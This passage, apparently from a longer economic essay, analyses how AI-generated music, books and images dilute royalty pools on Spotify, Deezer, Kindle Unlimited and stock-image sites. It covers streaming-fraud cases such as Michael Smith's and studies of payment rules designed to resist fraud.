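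Mankiw and Whinston also showed that a market can have too few sellers when products differ, because buyers gain from the added variety and a new seller doesn't collect the full value of that gain. Royalties, for example, don't fully reflect how much a listener gains from finding an AI track they love. The theory therefore doesn't establish whether AI music does more harm than good. That depends on how much listeners value the additional tracks, which may not be very much when they already have 250 million to choose from.

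Streaming services also pay as much for a play of a song the listener barely notices as for a play of their favourite, because subscribers pay nothing extra for each track. Wolters Kluwer's *Music streaming debates series part 2*, citing work by Friedrichsen and colleagues, describes a serious risk of dilution when listeners are willing to play AI music but less willing to pay for it. A pro-rata service pays the full rate for an AI track even if low willingness to pay would hold down its price in a shop.

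*Weighted Pro-Rata* (Gierens, 2026) makes a similar objection to paying the same rate for music that people choose and music that a playlist or algorithm selects for them. Gierens calls the second kind programmed listening, and it accounts for 40% of Spotify's streams. When a service promotes some artists this way, it lowers the payments to all the others. Gierens proposes giving programmed plays less weight, which could raise the rate for chosen plays by up to 67%. The rate would rise that much if programmed plays earned nothing, since the other 60% of plays would then divide the whole pool (1 / 0.6 = 1.67). The change would reduce what AI tracks earn only if they depend on programmed listening more than other music does.

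Excess entry is worse when a pool pays for works that nobody uses. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) discusses funds that divide money from AI developers among contributors according to how much material each has supplied, as the stock-image agency Shutterstock does. Without a reliable way to detect AI content, such a fund may encourage contributors to submit large amounts of it. When payment depends on the amount supplied, AI content receives a share of the money equal to its share of uploads, unlike in music streaming.

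### Whether AI tracks add listening

Under pro-rata payment, AI music that attracts extra listening, such as background sound that runs all night, takes almost as much money from other musicians as AI music that replaces plays of their songs. Suppose AI tracks get 30 million plays on the hypothetical service. If these replace human-made plays in equal proportion across the catalogue, total plays stay at 1 billion and the $700 song loses $21.00. If all 30 million are extra, total plays rise to 1.03 billion, the payment per play falls, and the song loses $20.39, even though people listen to just as much human-made music as before.

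Extra listening helps other creators only if it brings in revenue, and even a new subscriber may add less to the pool than their plays draw from it. The average subscriber on the hypothetical service plays 1,000 tracks a month. Someone who joins only for AI music and plays 1,000 tracks adds $7 to the pool, and their plays send about $7 to AI tracks. If they play 3,000, they still add $7, but about $21 goes to AI tracks, and the extra $14 or so comes out of other creators' royalties.

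The defence is partly right under user-centric payment. If a new subscriber plays only AI tracks, only their own $7 goes to those tracks, and nobody else's income changes. But if an existing subscriber who plays 100 human-made tracks adds 900 AI ones, the amount human musicians receive from that subscriber falls from $7 to 70 cents.

There is little direct evidence on whether people play AI tracks in addition to other music or instead of it. Wendel reports that many new Deezer subscribers already had AI tracks in their playlists, and tracks saved in ordinary playlists probably replace other songs at least some of the time. Moussallam, who works at Deezer, told Michigan Public in 2025 that the company had wondered whether AI music was a new niche genre or a habit of younger listeners, and had so far found neither. Cirisano (2026) likewise argues in *Why have we yet to hear an AI-generated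 hit?* that AI tracks often compete in the same spaces as the music their generators were trained on, although they have "barely made a dent in demand". A better test would be whether subscribers' total listening time rose after they started playing AI tracks.

### Where the loss falls

The answer matters more for who loses than for how much they lose. When AI plays are extra, they lower the payment per play, so every human-made song loses the same percentage. When AI plays replace others and total plays stay the same, the payment per play doesn't change. The whole loss then falls on the songs that people stopped playing. If all of these belong to one genre, and b is that genre's share of paid plays before AI tracks arrived, then

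loss to the genre's musicians = a / b

An average loss too small for most musicians to notice could still be serious for those who make background music. Suppose music for sleep, study and relaxation makes up 5% of plays, a figure chosen only for illustration, and AI tracks take their entire 0.46% share of paid plays from it. Human musicians who make this music would lose 9.2% of their royalties, about $32,000 out of $350,000 a month, while a rock band would lose nothing. If AI tracks' share rose to 3%, the background musicians would lose 60%.

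Industry sources expect the loss to fall on background music. IT Brief UK reports that AI music use appears strongest in background and ambient listening, while human-led releases still dominate the mainstream charts. *In an AI age people still want the radio star*, by the consultancy Bain, predicts that AI will provide a cheap, royalty-free alternative for sleep and study music on streaming services, and for music licensed for films, games and advertisements. Listeners rarely care who the artist is in these uses, so a generated track is a close substitute. Neither source measures how much income musicians have lost.

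The choice of payment rule might also matter most for background music, because people can leave it on for hours. CNM calculated that new age music, much of which is background music, would be among the genres losing more than 5% of their royalties under user-centric payment, which suggests that its listeners play more music than average. If AI tracks replace this kind of music, they get a larger share of the pool under pro-rata payment than they would under user-centric payment.

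The damage may extend beyond background music. A guest on Science Friday's *AI music breaking onto charts* said that the AI songs reaching the charts tend to come from niche genres with fairly fixed formulas, such as country, which are easier to imitate convincingly. The singer SZA told the magazine i-D that AI imitation was "happening disproportionately with Black music", according to Michigan Public. Losses could also differ between countries, because Spotify divides a separate royalty pool in each one. An artist whose audience lives where AI tracks are popular would lose more than the worldwide average, even if none of their own fans played an AI track.

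## Fake listening and AI-generated tracks

An AI track can earn royalties without an audience if somebody fakes the listening. Streaming fraud is as old as streaming, but *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms* (McEvoy, 2025) explains that it used to be easier to spot. Fraudsters uploaded a few tracks and had bots play them repeatedly, and a song by an unknown act attracts attention when it suddenly gets millions of plays. If the same plays are spread across a very large number of tracks, no single track stands out, and music generators have removed almost all the cost of making that many tracks.

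Spreading fake plays across many tracks helps a fraudster hide them, though it does not bring in more money under pro-rata payment. AI-generated tracks are therefore useful to a fraudster even if no listener would ever choose them.

### What one account can take from the pool

On the hypothetical service, a play is worth $0.007 and the average subscriber plays 1,000 tracks a month. Suppose a fraudster opens one more account at the full $10 price and plays their own tracks 10,000 times that month. The account adds $7 to the pool, but the fraudster receives about $70 from it. The fraudster makes $60 after the fee, the service keeps its usual $3, and other creators lose $63.

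Under user-centric payment, the same account could direct only its own $7, no matter how many tracks it played, so the fraudster would lose $3 a month on every account.

Deezer uses a partial remedy. McEvoy reports that once a user passes 1,000 plays, further plays generate royalties at a much lower rate. On the hypothetical service, a monthly limit like this would let one account direct $7 with its first 1,000 plays and little more after that. It would also reduce what real heavy listeners contribute to the musicians they play.

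### The case against Michael Smith

The first criminal prosecution in the United States for AI-assisted streaming fraud was of Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina. Between 2017 and 2024, he collected royalties from Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music for plays by bots. According to Complex, he began with his own catalogue and later added AI-generated music. He eventually had hundreds of thousands of AI songs, which the bots played billions of times.

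Compton (2026) reports in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* that Smith ran up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time. The accounts produced 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). At roughly $0.003 a play, those plays would have earned about $243,000. The accounts paid their subscription fees, as Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms*, but each one earned more in royalties than it cost.

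Smith told associates in 2018 and 2019 emails quoted in the indictment that they needed a great many songs to get around the services' anti-fraud policies, according to The Daily Muck's *Feds Charge Man with "Music Streaming Fraud" for Distributing AI-Made Songs*. Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026) reports that a distributor flagged his plays as abuse in March 2018. Smith denied the abuse, and the royalties continued for years.

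Prosecutors charged Smith in September 2024 with conspiracies to commit wire fraud and money laundering. They alleged that he had taken more than $10 million and that his associates included the chief executive of an AI music company (Lewis Silkin, *AI hits a sour note in US streaming fraud lawsuit*, 2024; McEvoy). On 19 March 2026, he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud conspiracy, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. He agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, the amount prosecutors said he had obtained (Curcio, *North Carolina Man Pleads Guilty in $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud Case*, 2026).

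Judge John Koeltl sentenced Smith to 18 months in prison on 6 October 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for nearly four years. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that Smith's lawyers wanted him to avoid prison altogether, arguing partly that his scheme hadn't really affected any artists or songwriters. The prosecution and industry groups disputed this.

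The defence was right that no individual musician lost much. Spread evenly over seven years, $8.09 million is about $1.2 million a year, or 0.01% of what Spotify alone paid out in 2025. At that rate, the song that earned $700 would lose 7 cents. But the losses add up to the full amount Smith took, and musicians have no practical way of noticing them, so their complaints are unlikely to expose this kind of fraud.

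### Payment rules that make fake accounts unprofitable

Researchers have looked for payment rules under which fake accounts would lose money even if nobody detected them. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero propose a condition called click-fraud-proofness, which requires that when one subscriber changes what they play, no artist's payment changes by more than that subscriber's fee. User-centric payment meets this condition, but pro-rata payment doesn't. They reason that a service can't know whether anybody is listening when a song plays, so it should pay for the play, but not too much. Yu (2026), in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, gives the example of the band Vulfpeck, which released an album of silent tracks and asked fans to stream it while they slept.

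Click-fraud-proofness applies to each artist separately, which is a weakness when one person controls many fake artists. Ghosh and colleagues therefore set conditions for groups of artists:

- Fraud-proofness: adding fake accounts never raises a group's combined payment by more than those accounts' fees.
- Bribery-proofness: getting existing subscribers to change what they play never raises a group's combined payment by more than those subscribers' fees.
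- Sybil-proofness: artists can't earn more by splitting into several identities.

User-centric payment meets all three, while pro-rata payment meets only the last. A third rule, which divides each subscriber's fee equally among all the artists they played, prevents fraud and bribery but rewards splitting. If a subscriber plays one band and one AI act, each gets $3.50. If the AI act's owner releases the same tracks under nine names and the subscriber plays all nine, the owner gets $6.30 and the band gets 70 cents. This rule would be a poor choice now that a new act costs almost nothing to create.

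A fraud-proof rule cannot pay roughly the same amount for every play. Ghosh and colleagues proved that a rule is neither fraud-proof nor bribery-proof if it always keeps the highest payment per play within a fixed multiple of the lowest. Under user-centric payment, a play earns $7 if it is the subscriber's only play that month, but about a quarter of a cent if it is one of 3,000. Musicians with very active fans therefore earn less per play. They also gain little when those fans play them more, because each fan's fee stays the same.

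To narrow these differences, Ghosh and colleagues designed a rule called ScaledUserProp. The service takes a larger commission from light listeners and a smaller one from heavy listeners, then divides the rest of each subscriber's fee among the artists they played. On the hypothetical service, every play would be worth $0.007, the same as under pro-rata payment, as long as nobody played more than 1,429 tracks a month. No account could direct more than its own $10 fee to artists, so a fake account could at best break even.

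The researchers tested the rule on listening histories from about 583,000 people. The rule produced smaller differences in pay per play than the other two fraud-proof rules, especially when the service kept a substantial share of revenue. Its drawback is that the musicians a light listener plays would receive even less of that listener's fee than under user-centric payment. Critics of pro-rata payment already object that light listeners' money goes to other people's favourites.

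Yu argues that pro-rata payment can survive without such changes. The conditions above guard against accounts that play any number of tracks, whereas real services detect many of the accounts that play too much. What matters is how many plays a fake account can make before the service notices. For an uploader with almost no real listeners, fraud pays only if that number is higher than

average plays per subscriber × cost of a fake account / amount the account adds to the pool

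On the hypothetical service, this is 1,000 × $10 / $7, or 1,429 plays. If identity checks doubled the cost of a fake account to $20, the figure would be 2,857.

Yu also shows that when detection is too weak to prevent fraud, the number of fake plays still has a limit, because every additional play lowers the payment per play. But that limit can be high. If fake accounts could each make 3,000 plays without being noticed, a fake play would cost a third of a cent, and fraudsters could keep adding accounts until the payment per play fell from 0.7 cents to about that amount. The service would then have almost four fake plays for every real one, and the $700 song would earn about $333.

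To avoid this, Yu suggests dividing part of the pool by each rule. In the example with 3,000 plays per account, the service would have to divide about 79% of the pool by user-centric payment to make fraud unprofitable, leaving only about 21% for pro-rata payment. A minimum number of plays, like Spotify's 1,000, doesn't help much in Yu's model. Fraudsters already exceed a low minimum, and if it is slightly higher, they buy more fake plays to qualify, which leaves every artist worse off, including the fraudsters. Yu did not analyse very high minimums, which would also exclude many honest musicians.

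None of these results covers every kind of account. Ghosh and colleagues assume in their guarantees that each account pays the full fee, and they leave services with free, advertising-funded accounts to later research.

### How much fraud Deezer finds

Deezer reported that up to 85% of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of plays across its whole catalogue, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. The share for AI tracks varied from month to month, and 85% was the highest, according to TechRepublic's *Deezer Moves to Demonetize AI-Generated Music Streams Amid Widespread Fraud*.

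Most fake plays nevertheless went to tracks that Deezer had not classed as fully AI-generated. AI tracks got at most 3% of all plays, so their fraudulent plays made up no more than 2.55% of the total, less than a third of the 8% that were fraudulent overall. A service that removed every AI track would therefore still have most of its fraud, at least until the fraudsters adapted.

Wendel presents the 85% as evidence that people upload AI tracks mainly to commit fraud, but the figure describes plays, not uploaders. A few people with bots could produce most of the plays, while many more upload songs honestly and get almost no listeners. Tidal found that 96% of its AI tracks had no plays in three months, which fits this explanation because an uploader with bots would normally use them.

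Services identify fraud mainly from how accounts behave. Thibault Roucou, Deezer's royalties director, told McEvoy that the company has used AI since 2017 to detect suspicious content and fraudulent behaviour by users. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Spotify's software uses listening patterns, where an account connects from, and other information.

This makes fraud figures much harder to check than counts of AI music. Wu and colleagues could test Deezer's AI detector by uploading songs whose origin they knew. To test its fraud detection, they would have needed the listening records of individual accounts and a way to tell which accounts were fake. Deezer's published error rates for its AI detector don't apply to fake plays. The 85% could include genuine plays that looked suspicious, and it leaves out fake plays that looked normal.

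Estimates of the total cost of fraud are even less certain. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate of $300 million a year. Morgan Hayduk, co-chief executive of the fraud-detection company Beatdapp, told McEvoy that the industry loses at least $1 billion. Beatdapp has a commercial interest in a high figure. Hayduk valued each percentage point of the market at a couple of hundred million dollars, so his estimate implies that fraudsters take about 5% of royalties. Deezer's 8% is not far from this, but it doesn't measure lost money because Deezer withholds payment for the fraud it detects.

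### Who pays for mistakes

When a service misses fraud under pro-rata payment, other rights holders bear the loss in proportion to their plays. The service loses nothing directly, because it pays out the same share of its revenue, and the hypothetical service keeps $3 from each fake account. It still has indirect reasons to fight fraud, such as protecting its relations with record companies and the quality of its recommendations. McEvoy notes that fake plays distort those recommendations and the data that musicians use to plan tours.

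If a service wrongly flags an honest musician's $700 song and rejects all its plays, that musician loses $700 and everyone else in the pool gains about 0.01%, or 7 cents for another song that earns $700. Spotify also issues fines when it judges that too many plays are fraudulent, and in July 2026 Deezer announced that it would remove AI tracks used for streaming fraud. Even when the plays are fake, the musician may not have meant to cheat. According to McEvoy, some companies sell fake plays to musicians by presenting them as a legitimate way to build a career.

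Musicians with small, devoted audiences are especially easy to mistake for fraudsters. Some people play music for most of the day, so heavy listening alone doesn't prove fraud. Ghosh and colleagues instead suggest looking for groups of artists who gain unusually large amounts from particular accounts. Fraudsters can avoid detection by spreading plays over many artists if the search checks only one artist at a time, but a search that checks groups of any size may flag honest artists whose fans play little else.

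Ghosh and colleagues also proved that finding the most suspicious group of a limited size is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is sure to solve every large case in a reasonable time. A service can still catch many fraudsters by making good guesses and using information besides play counts. But guesses produce errors, and cheap AI tracks are likely to increase them by letting fraudsters spread their plays more thinly. Each track then looks more like the obscure music that most musicians make, so the fraud is harder to catch without also flagging honest artists.

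## Books and the Kindle Unlimited subscription pool

Amazon sets the size of the Kindle Unlimited fund, so it can add money to make up for dilution, unlike a music service that pays out a fixed share of its revenue.

Amazon counts reading in standardised pages, so authors can't earn more by using a larger font. The average US rate for the first half of 2025 was about 0.43 cents a page. At that rate, an author earns $1.28 when a subscriber finishes a 300-page novel and about nine cents when the subscriber stops after 20 pages. An AI-generated book therefore takes little from the fund unless people keep reading it.

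A page counts only once per subscriber, so a bot earns nothing by rereading a book, whereas it can earn money by replaying the same song all month. But anyone who can generate books cheaply can keep supplying the bot with new pages. At 0.43 cents a page, an account that costs $11.99 a month would recover its fee after about 2,800 pages, or between nine and ten 300-page novels.

Amazon requires authors to sell the digital edition of an enrolled book only through its own publishing service. Authors who dislike the rate would have to withdraw the book from the subscription before selling that edition in other shops.

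### The fund and the payment per page

Amazon announces the size of the fund each month but not the payment per page. Written Word Media's *kdp global fund payouts* lists the fund since 2014 and estimates the US payment per page by dividing subscription royalties by pages read. The payment varies by season, and July and August are usually among the lowest months, according to *Kindle Unlimited readership stays high in August 2022*. The table therefore compares averages for the first six months of each year.

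| January to June | Monthly fund | US payment per page | Pages read per month (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $41.9 million | 0.446 cents | 9.4 billion |
| 2023 | $46.4 million | 0.416 cents | 11.1 billion |
| 2024 | $51.8 million | 0.424 cents | 12.2 billion |
| 2025 | $56.7 million | 0.428 cents | 13.3 billion |

The last column is a rough estimate because it divides a worldwide fund by the US rate, and Amazon pays different rates in other countries.

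The payment per page was 4% lower in early 2025 than in early 2022, so an author earns about five cents less when a subscriber finishes a 300-page novel. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) found that monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in mid-2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. This growth does not explain the drop in payment well, because the payment fell between 2022 and 2023, before most of the growth, and then rose slightly for two years while releases climbed.

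Just Publishing Advice's *Kindle Unlimited Royalties Fall Even More For Authors* correctly says that authors earn less per page than they did a few years ago, but the decline began before generative AI. Authors received 0.58 cents a page in July 2015, the first month on Written Word Media's list. The lowest payment on the list, 0.399 cents, was for July 2023.

Written Word Media's figures end in June 2025, before releases reached triple their 2022 level. The fund that month was $58.1 million. For June 2026 Amazon reported $67.0 million, 15% more, but under the label "Total KDP Select Author Earnings", which may include payments other than those for pages read. If the two amounts are comparable, the payment per page fell if subscribers read over 15% more pages. It is therefore unclear whether the payment fell while releases were rising fastest.

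The same fund now also pays for audiobooks. When Amazon renamed the service Kindle+ on 22 October 2026, it began paying authors for pages that US subscribers listen to, as Caron (2026) explains in *Kindle+ for Authors*. This includes computer-narrated "virtual voice" audiobooks, which Amazon enrols automatically along with the e-book. Amazon pays only once if a subscriber reads a page and then listens to it, but people who listen while driving or cooking may get through more pages in total. The payment per page would then fall unless Amazon added money. Caron, who coaches self-published authors, still expects the change to be neutral or good for authors who use it.

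A steady payment per page doesn't guarantee a steady income, because an author also needs readers. Subscribers read about 41% more pages in early 2025 than three years before, but they had far more books to choose from. Reimers and Waldfogel cite reports that the Kindle Unlimited catalogue grew from 1 million titles in 2018 to more than 5 million in 2025, counting audiobooks, comics and magazines. Over the same years, the fund grew from about $22 million a month to $57 million, so the average per title fell from about $22 a month to $11. Much of the catalogue's growth came before AI-generated books, and the average is a poor guide to what a typical title earns when a few titles get most of the reading. Measuring AI's effect therefore requires sales data for individual books.

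### AI text in self-published fiction

In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected data on 14,419 self-published e-books in genres such as romance, crime and fantasy. They excluded titles with practically no sales, then picked the books at random from those released between January 2023 and March 2026. One of the five largest publishers supplied daily sales, prices and sales ranks through June 2026.

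The researchers obtained the full text of each book from authors, libraries or Amazon, and ran every chapter through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram splits a text into passages and labels each one. A book's score is the percentage of passages that Pangram does not label as human-written. None of the books came with a disclosure of whether they contained AI text.

| Passages with detected AI text | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
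|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The sales and revenue figures cover each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale. In that time, the average book with over 25% AI text earned about half as much as the average book with none.

Many of these books are not fully AI-generated, since a person may have written up to three-quarters of the text. With a 50% cutoff, the AI group shrinks to 15.0% of titles and 7.1% of revenue. In Pangram's own tests, it wrongly flagged only 0.04% of texts, but a single flagged passage is enough to move a long novel out of the no-AI group. The middle group therefore probably includes some books that people wrote alone.

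Books with over 25% AI text went from almost no sales in early 2023 to about 20% of the sample's sales in the second quarter of 2026. The share of books with no AI text fell to about 60%. Chakrabarty and colleagues also ranked the top 25 sampled books in each genre for every quarter. By the end of the period, books with over 25% AI text made up 31% of new entries to these rankings.

AI-heavy books' one-fifth share of sales is far higher than the share of Spotify's payouts that went to AI tracks, which was about 0.3%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Spotify's payouts cover songs of every age, while the book sample contains only books released since the start of 2023, and the music figure counts only fully AI-generated work. Older books also draw on the Kindle Unlimited fund, so AI-heavy books probably receive well under a fifth of it. Even so, AI text has spread further in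 popular fiction than AI-generated tracks have in music.

The highest-earning book with over 25% AI text brought in $643,000 from 80,431 sales in its first year, before Amazon's commission, and the top 15 each brought in at least $220,000. Some producers rely on quantity instead. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times report about an author known as Coral Hart, who released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 per book.

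Not everyone who tried AI became more productive. Of 824 authors who had released a book with over 25% AI text, 385 released another within the next year, and 287 of those published more per month than they had before.

The highest-earning AI-heavy books also shared more language with existing books than the highest-earning books with no AI text did. The researchers looked for phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a very large sample of the web. These phrases covered 45.0% of the text in the 50 highest-earning AI-heavy books and 37.7% in the 50 highest-earning books with no AI text. The overlap doesn't prove copying, but it suggests that successful AI-heavy novels stay close to what readers of the genre already know.

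### How strong the evidence of dilution is

Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the number of released books grew 38.3-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the number of books selling each quarter grew 19.2-fold, but their revenue grew only 8.9-fold. These figures are weak evidence of dilution because the sample starts in January 2023 with an almost empty catalogue.

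If authors had released the same number of books every quarter, the total would have grown 13-fold by the end of the 13th quarter. It grew 38.3-fold, so releases per quarter averaged about three times their initial level. The number of selling books started from the same low base.

The same problem affects revenue per selling book, which fell by 54% on these figures (8.9 / 19.2 = 0.46). Every book in the sample was new in early 2023, but by 2026 many were two or three years old. Most books sell less as they age, so revenue per selling book would have fallen even if nobody had used AI.

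Comparing books released in different years avoids this problem, because each book is measured over its first 90 days. Among books that sold at least one copy, revenue per book fell in six of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. For books with no AI text, it fell in seven of the eight, so the decline isn't just due to many poor sellers lowering the average.

The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where revenue per book with no AI text rose by 35%. AI text reached this genre last and spread least there, so Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a general slump in the market probably doesn't explain the losses elsewhere. That argument is reasonable, but it rests on one genre, and an unrelated shift in readers' tastes towards fantasy would produce the same results. Revenue per book also rose in 2024 before falling in 2025, although AI text was spreading in both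 years.

The researchers also compared months and genres with different amounts of AI text. Books with no AI text held about 88% of top-25 places where AI-heavy books were rarest and 63% where AI-heavy books were most common. Some of this difference is expected because the number of places is fixed. When a larger share of the available books contains AI text, those books will take more of the top places even if they are no better than before.

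Books with no AI text had a larger share of sales than AI-heavy books in every group of genres, but their lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles were in Kindle Unlimited. Their lead in revenue was 8.4 points smaller. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of book compete more directly in those genres because readers borrow from a shared pool.

The comparison can't show that the subscription caused the difference, as the paper acknowledges. It ranks only eight genres and leaves out those in the middle. People who use AI to write quickly may prefer genres whose fans read a lot, and those fans have good reason to subscribe. Subscribers also pay nothing extra to try an unknown author, which could help AI-heavy books under any payment rule.

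The sales figures also appear to include Kindle Unlimited reading, because the publisher's data don't separate it from ordinary purchases. The researchers calculate revenue by multiplying each sale by the book's price. If a subscriber borrows a 300-page novel priced at $4.99, the calculation may record $4.99, while the author receives at most $1.28. The 11.3% is therefore an estimate of AI-heavy books' share of revenue at full price, and their share of authors' actual income could be higher or lower.

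### What happened when releases tripled

Reimers and Waldfogel used Amazon's search results to count new English-language e-books in 30 categories of fiction and nonfiction, and found about ten million released between 2020 and 2025. Travel had 9.1 times as many releases in its peak month of 2025 as in its peak month of 2022, and self-help had 5.3 times as many.

For the May 2026 version of the paper, Reimers and Waldfogel ran the AI detector Pangram on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books. The share with AI text was close to zero until the end of 2022, then rose to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and over 60% during 2025. The growth in releases points to a similar share. If people still wrote 100,000 books a month without AI in late 2025, the other 200,000 monthly releases would be 67% of the total.

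This is far more than the 37% of books in which Chakrabarty and colleagues found any AI text. Their sample has no nonfiction, where AI text is most common, and leaves out books that hardly sold.

Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of customer ratings to measure how many people read a book. They checked this measure against estimated sales and adjusted it for the time since release. In the same category and month, books with AI text had 61% fewer ratings than those without. They also had a lower average star rating, 4.22 compared with 4.46.

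Most of the gap in readership arises because authors whose earlier books had few readers were more likely to adopt AI. When the economists compared books by the same author, AI itself accounted for only 35% to 40% of the gap. The gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025, apparently because the models improved.

Amazon has done little to limit how many books one person can release. Reimers and Waldfogel cite a September 2023 Guardian report that Amazon had limited authors to self-publishing three books a day after concerns about AI. That limit still allows 1,095 books a year. In eight narrow categories for which the economists collected every release, the tenth most productive author published about 20 books a year before 2023 and more than 100 in 2025.

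One author in those categories had 456 titles, which together had received 37 ratings. That output was well within the daily limit. A daily cap can stop somebody from uploading thousands of books at once, but it barely restrains the authors who produce the most.

### Why more books might help readers

Cheaper production can benefit readers even if most new books are poor. Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel made this argument about recorded music in 2018, after digital technology had made releasing songs much cheaper. The argument depends on quality being hard to predict.

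Suppose 1 in 100 novels succeeds and nobody can tell in advance which. If authors publish 1,000 novels, readers get 10 successes. If lower costs lead them to publish 2,000, readers get 20, including some that a publisher would have turned down. If publishers could predict quality perfectly, they would already have released the best 1,000, and the rest would add little.

The argument is weaker if the added novels are less likely to succeed than existing ones. If only 1 in 1,000 of them succeeds, another 1,000 bring readers one more success instead of ten. AI might lower the odds by helping people with little skill finish a book, or raise them by helping good writers.

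Reimers and Waldfogel compared books at the same rank among each month's releases in a category. The top 200 were no more widely read in categories where releases had grown quickly. Below the top 200, the book at a given rank had more readers than the book at that rank in earlier years. So far, AI has increased the number of moderately popular books but not the number of big successes.

Readers benefit from a popular new book, but its earnings from the Kindle Unlimited fund reduce payments to other authors unless Amazon enlarges the fund.

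### Why the estimated benefit shrank

Reimers and Waldfogel tried to put a number on the benefit using consumer surplus, the value that buyers get from what is on offer beyond what they pay for it. In the simplest version of their model,

consumer surplus is proportional to ln(1 + e^δ₁ + e^δ₂ + …)

where δ₁, δ₂ and so on measure how attractive each book is to readers, judging by how many people read it. The version they used also allows for some books being substitutes for each other.

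The estimate in a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) paper has fallen sharply during 2026. One of the intermediate figures comes from the NBER's summary of the paper, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026).

| Version | What it compares | Gain in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Books released in 2023–2025 with those released in 2020–2022 | 21%, or 53% if releases tripled |
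| NBER summary, 1 May 2026 | The same | About 5%, or 10% if releases tripled |
| Revision of May 2026 | All 2025 releases with only those that had no AI text | 7.2% |

The January paper summarized its results as a gain of "a quarter to a half". It had no data on which books contained AI text, so it attributed the whole difference between the two periods to AI. The highest estimate also assumed that every kind of book released in 2023–2025 would grow in number, including popular ones written by people, when only the number of AI books was growing.

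That doesn't explain why the gain had already dropped from 21% to about 5% by 1 May, since the NBER summary made the same comparison, still without AI detection. The economists must have changed the calculation or the data, but the summary doesn't give a reason.

The May revision makes a narrower estimate of how much readers would lose if the books with detected AI text were removed from each year's releases. The loss would be 0.4% for 2023, 3.3% for 2024 and 7.2% for 2025. The 2025 figure would be 3.2% if readers see books as much closer substitutes than the economists assumed, and 9.8% if they see them as less close. The abstract of the latest revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, simply reports that AI books raised consumer surplus "only modestly".

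A seven percent gain is small when more than half of the books contain AI text, and the figure is probably too high. Every book adds a positive amount to the formula, however few people read it, so the method can't show that AI books made readers worse off. The method leaves out the time readers spend sorting through poor books and the disappointment of those who buy one by mistake.

### Whether earlier authors lost out

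Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that AI has not displaced authors who were already publishing before 2023. Using all of the roughly 480,000 e-books released in the eight narrow categories since 2008, they estimated how many books these authors released in each period, adjusting for how output usually changes over a career. The number was steady until mid-2023 and higher from 2024 onward. According to the latest revision, these authors' output of books without AI text stayed stable, so the increase must have come from books containing AI text.

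Chakrabarty and colleagues, by contrast, describe harm to authors. Both findings can be true, because one concerns how many books authors publish and the other concerns how much each book earns. An author who used to release two novels a year at $5,000 each and now releases three at $3,000 each publishes 50% more but earns $1,000 less a year. Some authors may be publishing more because each book earns less.

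The findings on human-written books are harder to reconcile. Reimers and Waldfogel found that readership of books without AI text stayed roughly constant through 2025, while Chakrabarty and colleagues found that revenue from such books fell in most genres. Prices could explain part of the difference, since Reimers and Waldfogel measured readership by ratings, which don't reflect what a reader paid. The choice of books could also explain part of it, if losses in genre fiction disappear in an average over 30 categories. The ratings for recent books are also partly projected. A book released in late 2025 had been on sale for only a few months when Reimers and Waldfogel last checked it, and they estimated how many ratings it would have after six years.

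Chakrabarty and colleagues compared revenue from books without AI text from 2023 and 2025, but they didn't check whether the two groups of authors were equally established. If more of the 2025 books were by beginners with few fans, average revenue would fall even if every experienced author earned as much as before.

This disagreement could matter in court. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 case about training AI on copyrighted books, the American judge Vince Chhabria wrote that market dilution could decide whether such training is legal, but found that the writers suing Meta had presented no evidence of it. Chakrabarty and colleagues offer their results as that kind of evidence. The results make harm to genre fiction writers more plausible, but they don't establish that AI books caused it.

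A better study would track the same authors from before 2023, count purchases and subscription reading separately, and compare genres that received many AI books with genres that received few. Amazon has the sales and page counts to do this. It could also calculate how much of the Kindle Unlimited fund goes to books whose publishers have declared AI-generated content.

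## Images: competition for attention and sales

Stock-image agencies, which supply photographs and illustrations to businesses, bloggers and journalists, pay contributors for each licence. Extra AI images don't lower that payment, but they can reduce photographers' income by displacing their work in customers' search results.

Adobe Stock pays contributors 33% of the price of each image, according to Adobe's *Royalty rates for content* (2026). On a plan that costs $29.99 a month for 10 images, that is $0.99 per licence. If the customer licenses only four of the ten, contributors receive a total of $3.96. On the largest plans, which cover 350 or more items a month, contributors receive at least 33 to 38 cents per licence, depending on how many licences they have sold. A photographer with 100 licences a month might therefore earn from $33 to $99.

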